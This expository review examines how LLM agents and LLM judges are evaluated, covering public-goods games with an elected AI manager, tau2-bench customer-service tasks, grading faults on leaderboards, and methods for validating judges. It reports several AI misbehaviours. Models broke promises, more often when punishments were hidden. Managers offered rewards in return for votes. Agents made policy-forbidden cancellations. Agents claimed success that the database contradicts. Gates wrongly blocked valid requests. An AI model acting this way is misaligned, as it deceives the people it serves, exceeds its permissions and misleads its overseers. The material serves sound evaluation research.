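In the debates, observers had no power over the players. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested an observer that can punish. Their game has five players, who each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60% and is split equally. A player that contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

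payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 5

A player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if all five players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

The manager is one of the five players, so it has its own tokens at stake. It sees what each player contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens from its own earnings on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from another player or gives that player 3. In most versions, the players elect a manager every five rounds. When all five players run on the same model, the manager is another copy of the model it oversees.

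The table gives average contributions in groups of this kind. The last column comes from a version where the manager loses three tokens a round for holding the job.

| Model | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and elected manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
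| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.7 | not given |

Talk made a large difference to most models, but adding a manager clearly raised contributions only for GPT-4o. Grok cooperated in 16% of cases without talk or a manager, 95% with talk alone, and 100% with talk and a manager who could punish it. Seyedin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 16% to 100%, which combines the effects of talk and a manager. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation.

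The results vary a lot between runs. Seyedin and colleagues tested silent groups without a manager in two experiments. DeepSeek cooperated in 64% of cases in one and 97% in the other, while Gemini cooperated in 96% and 55.5%. Differences of this size between other conditions could therefore also be due to chance.

Mixed groups offer a cleaner test because the players could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every group. Without one, it was 99.5% in the group that excluded Qwen and between 80.5% and 90% in the five that included it. The manager seems to have mattered mainly when Qwen was present, although each unmanaged group played only two games. Even then, a manager was not always necessary, since one Qwen player among four Claude players cooperated almost fully without one.

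In another experiment, Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed four Qwen players. These groups cooperated in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 62% for Qwen players that could talk but had no manager. The published results list no punishments or rewards in these games, so the possibility of punishment may have been enough to raise cooperation. The manager's messages or its own contributions could also have raised it.

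Seyedin and colleagues measured broken promises by comparing each player's public statement with what it then contributed. They counted a promise as broken if the gap was more than 5 tokens or 25% of the promised amount. GPT-4o-mini converted vague statements into numbers, so a promise of a "high" contribution counted as about 17.5 tokens. People have not checked these conversions.

Without a manager, Qwen broke 20.3% of its promises when it could talk both publicly and privately. With a manager, the rate was between 13% and 33%, depending on how the group chose the manager. Enforcement may have raised Qwen's contributions, but it did not consistently make Qwen's promises more reliable.

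The researchers then reduced what players learned about punishments. In the open version, everyone sees who was punished and why. In the hidden version, only the punished player finds out. In the anonymous version, the punished player sees that it has lost tokens but not why.

| Model | Promises broken, open | Hidden | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | not given | 2.4% |
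| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | not given | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues describe this as cheating when no one is watching, although the manager saw every contribution in all three versions. The versions differed only in how public the punishments were. The experiment therefore tests whether visible punishments make players keep their word, but not what players would do if nobody could see their contributions.

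The increases are also small. Five games of 20 rounds contain 500 player turns, so even if every turn contained a promise, Claude's 2.0% would be about ten broken promises. All ten could come from a single game, and the paper gives no measure of variation between games. Its appendix lists only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen in this experiment, so the source of the Gemini and DeepSeek figures is unclear.

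A manager with its own interests is also a less neutral judge. When the job paid five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private deals, such as rewards in return for votes, which they had not done without the salary. Claude and Qwen, which already made such offers, made more of them, while GPT-4o still made none. Elections did little to correct this, because single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections.

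### A judge that joins the game in disguise

A judge can stay hidden by playing an ordinary character. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a life-simulation game about a family of five. The judge plays one family member and creates situations that reveal how another behaves. For example, to test whether a character helps around the house, the judge asks for a coffee and checks whether the character brings one. A character that agrees but doesn't bring the coffee fails the test.

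The judge can inspect the characters' relationships, memories and recent conversations, but it can influence the game only through what its own character says and does. It applies 32 human-written criteria covering behaviour such as comforting someone in distress, handling an insult or remembering an earlier concern.

Ryu and colleagues compared it with two judges that could only examine recorded sessions. One read the transcript once, and the other could search it. All three used GPT-5.4-mini and the same scoring rules, and each could answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence". The last three columns compare their verdicts with human labels.

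| Judge | Reached a verdict | Matched the human label | Recognised passes | Recognised failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the transcript | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Joins the game | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The largest difference was in conflicts and broken rules. Insults and broken promises rarely came up unprompted, so the two transcript judges reached a verdict in only about a fifth of these cases. The judge that joined the game always reached one, and matched the human label 96% of the time.

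The overall comparison counts "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch, even when the recorded session contained nothing to judge. If the undecided cases were spread evenly, the judge that joined the game was right in about 76% of the verdicts it gave, and the judge that searched the transcript in about 74%. Joining the game therefore helped mainly by producing evidence, and may not have made the verdicts much more accurate. All three judges did badly on memory, where even the judge that joined the game matched only 33% of human labels.

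When the judge creates the situation, its score measures only how the character responds to it. If the judge insults a character, for example, the score doesn't measure how often conflict would arise in ordinary play or how much of it a typical player would see. Developers who want to find faults before release may prefer this kind of score, but it can't replace a sample of normal sessions.

The judge may also give away the answer. If a child reaches for a kitchen knife and the judge warns that knives are dangerous, the character under test no longer has to notice the danger. Ryu and colleagues therefore use a separate model call to check each move the judge proposes and reject any that perform the desired behaviour or hint at it. In the knife example, the judge may tell the parent that the child is reaching for the knife, but may not call this dangerous. The paper does not compare results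 with and without the check, so it is unclear how much the judge still gives away.

The number of attempts also affects the verdict, because one serious failure outweighs any number of successes under the scoring rules, and the judge decides when to stop testing. A character that handles a situation well 90% of the time would pass 90% of single tests but only about 59% (0.9⁵) of sets of five. Two equally good characters could therefore get different verdicts because the judge tested one for longer. In practice, the judge was not too harsh overall, since it missed 40% of the failures that people identified and only 18% of the passes.

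Because the judge chooses its moves as the game develops, different characters also face different tests. Ryu and colleagues ran each type of character three times, which averages out some of this variation. A developer could compare models more fairly by fixing the opening situation and the number of attempts, and letting the judge improvise only its replies. The character would still not be told that it was being judged, although a capable model might guess this if a relative in the game kept starting arguments.

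## Customer-service agents: model judges against database records

Customer service leaves records that a program can check. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), usually written tau2-bench, is a widely used test that relies on such records. One language model is the player, here called the agent, and another acts as a customer with a request. The agent must follow a written policy and uses tools to look up or change entries in a database. In the airline version, the database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of the agent's twelve tools can change it.

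Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. In many tasks the agent should refuse the request and change nothing. For example, the airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance applies. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that the booking tool doesn't enforce these conditions, so the agent can cancel any reservation.

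*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, even though the policy ruled out the cancellation. The conversation ended politely. The database comparison failed the episode, but a model judge that read the transcript passed it.

### A judge that agreed with itself

Im ran two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four arrangements of gates, which makes 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 episodes. Im then scored every episode in four ways:

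- The **final-state score** is the benchmark's own comparison with the correct result.
- The **judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including the tool calls, but sees neither the policy nor the correct result.
- The **judge with policy** is the same model with the policy document added to its prompt.
- The **write check** is a short program that compares two facts: whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) and whether the agent made one. It doesn't check what the agent wrote.

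The judge scored each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state score on only 56.2% of episodes. The following table is based on Im's counts.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Final state: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 96% of all episodes, including 92% of those with a wrong final state. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the final-state score on 53.4% of episodes, almost as often as the real one. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.07 between the judge and the final-state score, but about 0.82 between the judge's two verdicts on the same episode. This consistency shows that the verdicts aren't random, but the judge can make the same mistake twice because both verdicts come from the same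 model, prompt and transcript.

### What two people decided

The final-state score can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on the request, 0.48 on the database decision and 0.31 on the policy. A meeting to clarify the policy criteria didn't improve agreement on that label. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

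The table shows how each method compared with people's labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. The published error rates are shares of all episodes, so the third and fourth columns divide them by the share that people failed (about 43%) or passed (about 57%). The last column covers the 11 labelled episodes in which the agent made a forbidden write, which means it changed the database when the right outcome was no change. All the judges in this table read full transcripts.

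| Method | Agreed with people | False passes, of episodes people failed | False alarms, of episodes people passed | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state score | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Write check | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 79% | 8% | 10 |
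| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 |

Im shortened long transcripts in the main experiment, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes with or without the policy. Giving it the full transcripts changed only one of those verdicts, so missing text was not the main problem.

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered fully correct. Without the policy, it was much better balanced, and its agreement with people did not differ significantly from the write check's. Its 6 passes out of 11 give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 79%. Statistical methods can correct an average score for a judge's known errors, but a company would still not know which cancellations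 to reverse.

The write check was certain to get a perfect result on the 11 episodes, because Im selected them partly for containing a write that the task didn't call for, which is what the check detects. The check was also given information about whether each task called for a write, which the judges had to work out.

A harder test is the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The write check caught 24 of these, Sol without the policy caught 34, and the final-state score caught 40. GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on its input. In 25 of the 29 cases the write check missed, the task did require a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The write check can therefore catch one serious kind of error with little compute, but it can't replace a check of the final state.

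None of the methods was good at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Without access to the policy, the GPT-4.1 mini judge agreed with people 67% of the time. The final-state score agreed with them 65% of the time, and labelling every episode compliant would have achieved 69%. You can't tell from the final state whether the agent made the required checks first. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in successful episodes, an ordinary agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its database writes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. In those cases, the database may have ended up correct only because the unchecked facts happened to allow the change.

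A larger study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), tested how well judges spot agents that claim success when the database shows otherwise. Across 9,876 tau2-bench episodes, no combination of five judges and five kinds of prompt achieved an AUROC above 0.65. The judges relied heavily on confident closing language, which may explain why they missed these failures. Simple detectors that used word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training, so the transcripts contained useful signs that the judges missed.

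### Gates that lacked the evidence

Im also tested whether a second model could prevent forbidden writes. GPT-4.1 mini, now acting as a verifier, checked each proposed write against the policy. The four arrangements were cumulative:

1. There was no verifier.
2. The verifier recorded its objection, but the write went ahead.
3. The agent received the objection and had up to two chances to revise the write, but its last version went ahead even if the verifier still objected.
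4. If the verifier still objected after those revisions, the system blocked the write and ended the episode.

According to the write check, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of the 540 episodes without a verifier (11.1%). Of these 60 episodes, 58 were among the 300 airline episodes and 2 were among the 240 retail ones, probably because fewer retail tasks require a refusal. The paired results imply that 54 of the 540 episodes under the strictest arrangement also contained a forbidden write. None of the differences I tested was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini showed the clearest sign of a benefit on airline tasks, where 11 forbidden writes occurred only without the gates and 4 only with them, but this could be chance.

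With GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the gates may have done harm. Disruptions outnumbered recoveries 17 to 4, where an episode counted as successful if the agent made a write when the task called for one and made none otherwise. The difference could be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.03 before correction and 0.24 after, but the recorded steps show how the gates could cause an otherwise successful episode to fail.

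The verifier received only the latest 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If these still exceeded 6,000 characters in total, it received only the latest eight messages. In one episode, the agent proposed a valid change to a pending order, but the order's status began at character 950 of a database reply and was cut off. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the text it received did not confirm that the order was pending, and the system ended the episode.

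In another episode, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but the shorter window left out those messages. The verifier rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, twice on the grounds that the customer was not authenticated, and the agent gave up. The ordinary judge passed both episodes, even though neither customer got the change they were entitled to.

Such cuts were more common in retail, where 59.4% of database replies exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline domain. This fits the pattern of harm, but Im traced the fault in only two episodes and did not fix it and rerun the experiment. Missing evidence explains the refusals of valid requests better than it explains the forbidden airline writes that got through. The verifier may have misjudged those writes, since the same model passed all 11 forbidden writes when it judged them with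 the policy and the full transcript.

### Gates that read the database

A gate can avoid this loss of evidence by looking up the facts itself. Zhang, Kweon and Han had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules, and a program checked each proposed write against those rules and the current database. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, rule-breaking writes fell from 26 to 0 over 100 episodes. Episodes with any wrong write fell from 54 to 35, and the success rate rose from 39% to 54%. The researchers counted violations with the same rules, so the count must be zero if the program works. The higher success rate is better evidence that the gate helped.

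In another test, the program advised the agent instead of blocking it. The program returned a rule-breaking write once with an explanation, but allowed it if the agent repeated the same call. The agent made eight rule-breaking writes under this setup. In one case, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". The success rate was 49%, not clearly different from the gate's 54%, so the strongest evidence for blocking over advising is that blocking stopped the remaining violations.

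The same gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 73.0% of episodes without it and 75.5% with it. This agent seldom broke the rules. Its incorrect database writes were more often permitted changes with the wrong flight, passenger or payment details, which checking eligibility rules can't reveal.

Programs can also refuse valid requests if their rules are wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, also had a model convert written policy into rules. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool until the customer was authenticated. The ban included the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Their system tests for such faults before using the rules, and repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones. When the system enforced the remaining rules, the share of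 airline writes that broke policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116).

The two agents Im tested date from April 2025. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results from November 2026, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 80% of airline tasks, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1 in the original tests by Barres and colleagues. Newer agents may therefore make fewer forbidden writes, leaving fewer for a gate to block.

### When the grading program does not run

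An exact checker is useful only if it runs and has the correct answer. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the published records of HAL, a public leaderboard at Princeton that uses tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. HAL ran nine models with two agent programs, the general-purpose Generalist and Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark. On the 41 airline tasks (out of 50) that involved the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling.

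The cause was how Generalist ended its conversations. The grading program ran only if the agent called a tool that ended the episode or the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without triggering either, so the program graded only 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. HAL stored the ungraded episodes as failures.

Liu used the saved actions to grade the missing episodes under the benchmark's rules. This raised Generalist's score on the 41 tasks from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required the agent to leave the database unchanged, but 23 of the episodes stored as failures contained a write that the task required. Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have made the score too high. If about half of the episodes on these tasks were graded, Generalist succeeded in about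 59% of those, compared with the corrected 43%.

Liu found other faults that produced equally plausible results. The grading program carried out the reference actions itself to find the correct final state. HAL's records listed these among the agent's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline episodes. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A judge that read such a record could credit the agent with work it never did. In tau2-bench's telecom domain, a regrading command rebuilt some episodes without the customer's tools, and four scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

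The reference answers can also be wrong. HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. One older reference solution in tau2-bench cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel, so the gate built by Zhang, Kweon and Han appeared to make a mistake when it refused to allow the cancellation. Barres and colleagues found that in 13 of 100 airline conversations, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task.

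Liu recommends publishing the share of episodes that the grading program scored. Readers who saw "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known not to trust the comparison. HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but as of early November they had not changed the archived scores.

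## Testing a judge: a text-world benchmark and the methods of validation

In customer service tasks, a database can expose a judge's mistakes, but many social games leave no such record. CrucibleBench (2026), which a group of friends built in their spare time with about $99 of computing, showed how much the lack of a record can matter. It is modelled on multi-user dungeons (MUDs), text games that date from the 1970s, but one language model plays alone. In a world of 12 rooms and four characters, the player has 50 turns either to win a character's trust or to identify a character in disguise. Thirteen models each played 25 times for each goal, for a total of 650 runs.

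Each player receives four behavioural scores, for pursuing its goal, adapting socially, keeping to the facts of the world and planning strategically. A program computes much of this from the game's records, but two of the scores rely heavily on a judge, Gemini Flash Lite. The judge labels the intent of each message and decides whether the message directly probes for something the player needs to know.

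When the team compared this judge with a second one, the two agreed on the probe label for 50.3% of messages. Kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.04, so chance alone would have produced about 48%. Agreement ranged from 21.7% to 84.8% across players. If the 21.7% refers to the same yes-or-no label, as seems likely, the judges gave opposite answers on 78% of that player's messages, which random mistakes would rarely produce. The two judges probably had different ideas of what counts as a probe, and that player's style exposed the difference.

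The team made this comparison after finding that removing the two scores that depended most on the judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth. It belongs to the same model family as the judge, but Davisb135, a member of the team, notes in *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* that this "isn't proof of bias". If all 13 players were equally likely to be the most affected, the chance of a model from the judge's family being the most affected would be at least 1 in 13. Removing the scores also changes what the ranking measures, so a player that adapted well would fall even if the judge were perfect. The leading players' scores were close, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a small change could move a player several places.

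One clear example is enough to show that a ranking depends on its judge, so even a small amateur study like this can show it. But nobody labelled the messages by hand, so the study can't establish which judge was right, and 50 runs per player are too few to settle which of the top models is best. Davisb135 calls the study a proof of concept and plans to add human players and more judges.

The judge's labels also affected the games, because they raised or lowered the characters' trust and suspicion. A wrong label early in a game could make every later conversation harder. Dropping the affected scores doesn't undo this, so a full test would have to replay the games with a different judge.

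### Human labels, and questions with two right answers

The obvious next step for CrucibleBench is to have people label some of the messages, but the result can depend on who labels them and what they are asked. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on players' plans for using software tools in business tasks such as IT support. A program scored each plan against a reference plan. One person checked 120 plans for hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores. Agreement was only 82.5% on whether each tool call had the right parameters, because the program penalised extra parameters that the person accepted.

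Which judge did best depended on this choice of ground truth. QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program, and GPT-OSS-120B with the person. Only one person did the checking, so it is unknown how much a second person would have disagreed.

Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose 100 people must label a comment as toxic or not toxic. Forty consider it clearly toxic, 30 consider it clearly harmless, and 30 would accept either label and split evenly, so the count is 55 to 45. A second comment that 55 people find clearly toxic and 45 find clearly harmless gets the same count. But 70 people would accept the label "toxic" for the first comment and only 55 for the second. This difference matters to a moderator who wants to remove anything that many people could reasonably call toxic.

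Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices of this kind can't show how many people would have accepted both answers. They propose asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. In an example with toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when they compared forced choices. When they compared all reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's.

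That 30% depends on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, because the existing human labels were all forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumed rates based on how the judges behaved, and the standard method did worse at higher rates.

The easiest remedy is to tell raters what to do with unclear cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a definition. Researchers who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items worked almost as well as a full set. If that is impossible, they recommend comparing the spread of the judge's answers with the spread of people's answers, instead of reducing people's answers to a majority vote. The same approach would suit lateral-thinking puzzles, where a guess can be true in one sense and false in another.

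### How much of the agreement is chance

The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies or called a tie, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Based on this difference, Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good replies from bad by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points.

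Chance can't explain all of that difference. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts. But the best judge's raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

and its published kappa is 0.51. A likely reason is that the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, part of the gap comes from measuring the two figures on different sets of replies. On RewardBench, where one reply is always the right choice, the average gap was only about 10 points, which is close to what a correction for chance would produce.

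The general advice to report kappa still holds, as does the finding that a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so it also separates good judges from bad much more clearly than MT-Bench does. A developer who needs a judge for a game with right and wrong moves would learn little from a benchmark of people's preferences like MT-Bench.

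### Planted errors and rare failures

A random sample of labelled episodes may contain no serious failures, so it can't show whether a judge would catch one. Researchers can instead plant failures and count how many the judge finds. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how they did this at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students. MagicSchool has 21 judges that each look for one kind of fault, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a mishandled crisis. A reply that fails can go to an analyst for review.

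Most flags wasted the analysts' time. A second model reviewed 140,000 failures that the judges had flagged over six months of use, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The team then prepared 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge, and 2,482 other test cases. They adjusted the judges to flag fewer of the other cases while still catching the severe failures.

Some judges now use a different model, and many have more lenient instructions. For example, the judge for excessive praise used to fail any reply with three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. It now fails a reply only if the praise is clearly excessive and dominates the reply. Sixteen of the 21 judges also now read a reply up to three, four or five times and flag it only if they fail it every time.

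| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were justified | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on these cases, and false alarms fell from 7.6% of verdicts to 0.09%. Half of the remaining flags were still wrong, because real failures were as rare as false alarms. The same problem affects any judge that looks for rare events in games. If one episode in 1,000 contains a serious failure, a judge that always catches it but wrongly flags 1% of the other episodes will raise about 11 flags per 1,000 episodes, and only one will be right.

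Requiring several failed readings removes false alarms that come from random variation. A judge that wrongly fails a good reply 5% of the time would do so three times only about once in 8,000 replies, if the readings were independent. The rule doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the reply in the same way each time. It also misses some real failures, since a judge that catches a fault 90% of the time would catch it in all three readings only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses for a review queue but warn against using the rule for front-line moderation, where a missed failure reaches the user.

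The audits before and after the changes aren't fully comparable, because the first relied partly on fixed rules and the second was entirely manual. This can't account for much of the improvement, since precision before the changes would have been only 3% even if the first audit had overlooked 100 real failures. More seriously, the team adjusted the judges on the same cases it used to measure them, so precision may be lower on new cases. The planted failures were also deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many subtle failures the judges miss. Even on similarly obvious failures, a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter.

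Researchers can also plant an error in the material a judge relies on. Verma and colleagues gave two judges a reference plan that belonged to a different task. On hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program 78.9% of the time with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. They conclude that it anchored on whatever reference it received. But if Gemini had followed the references closely, it should have done worse with the wrong one than with the right one, so the mere presence of a reference may have changed how it scored. The comparison is also less reliable because the paper's main results give 82.2% for what appears to be the same test with the right reference.

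### Repeated and reordered runs

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The customer-service judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of episodes but agreed with the database on only 56%. Swapping the order of two replies is a better test, because it shows whether the judge favours a reply for its position, which is one possible cause of consistent mistakes. Norman and colleagues had 16 judges repeat their verdicts and also read each pair of replies in both orders. Since every reply appeared equally often in each position, neither position should have won more than half the time.

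Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but it chose the same position in about 69% of its comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured neither position, so closely related models can differ widely in position bias.

An even split between positions can hide mistakes that cancel out, so counting how often swapping the answers changes the verdict is also useful. The median was 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed theirs less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

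Earlier research found that judges often preferred longer replies. For all 21 judges in the 2026 study, the correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one set of instructions, and a correlation can't separate length from quality. If longer replies were slightly worse, a judge that favoured length could still show no correlation. The replies also came from models that weren't being optimised for these judges' scores, whereas in the role-play experiments, players' replies kept getting longer when a judge's score was their reward.

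These tests need repeating when the judge changes, even if the developer didn't make the change. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind one judge, and the share of replies that passed the judge's check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues had to investigate before they could confirm that the replies had not become worse.

### When several judges make the same mistakes

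Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Verma and colleagues found no such gain when they combined six judges.

In the experiment, five players planned tool calls for 3,808 tasks, each written in an easy, medium and hard version, with the harder versions worded more vaguely. The judges gave each plan a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on four measures, including the choice of tools and the order of the calls. Agreement is 100% minus the average difference from the program's scores, so 80% doesn't mean that four verdicts in five were correct.

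On hard tasks without a reference plan, the judges levelled off at 77% to 82% agreement, whatever their size. The six together reached 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge. Pairs of judges gave the same score more often without a reference (92.6% of the time) than with one (79.1%). When there was no reference, the instructions told judges to give full marks by default, so they could easily agree on full marks for a plan whose faults they had all missed.

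The 77% to 82% range averages over large differences between players. The table shows the six judges' average agreement on hard tasks for each player, first with the original instructions and then with half marks as the default.

| Player | Full marks by default | Half marks by default |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 81.3% |
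| SmolLM3 3B | 70.6% | 76.2% |

Agreement differed by almost 14 points between players, but by less than 2 points between the best and worst judges when averaged over all five players. The judges did worst on the two smallest players, probably because those players made more mistakes and the judges ruled in a player's favour when unsure. Changing this default improved agreement for these two players and hardly affected the others. The limit on agreement therefore came partly from the instructions, but for the stronger players it seems to reflect how hard the tasks were to judge.

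### Correcting a pass rate, one player at a time

A researcher who knows how often a judge errs can correct its overall pass rate, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Two figures are needed. *Sensitivity* is the share of good episodes that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad episodes that it fails. The observed pass rate is made up of good episodes that pass and bad episodes that pass by mistake:

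observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge passes 70% of a player's episodes and has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its specificity is 0.7, the true success rate is

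(0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

If its specificity is only 0.5, the same observed rate means something quite different:

(0.70 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The denominator is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad episodes equally often. Any error in the observed rate is divided by *J*, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points when *J* is 0.6. In the customer-service tests, GPT-4.1 mini passed about 98% of good episodes and 89% of bad ones. Its *J* was therefore about 0.09, so a one-point error would become 11 points, and no formula could recover a useful success rate from its judgments.

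A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the player. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.7 for a player that makes obvious mistakes and 0.5 for one that makes subtle mistakes. If both players have an observed pass rate of 70%, their true success rates are 67% and 50%. A researcher who measured the judge's errors only on the first player and used them to correct both pass rates would wrongly conclude that the players were equally good.

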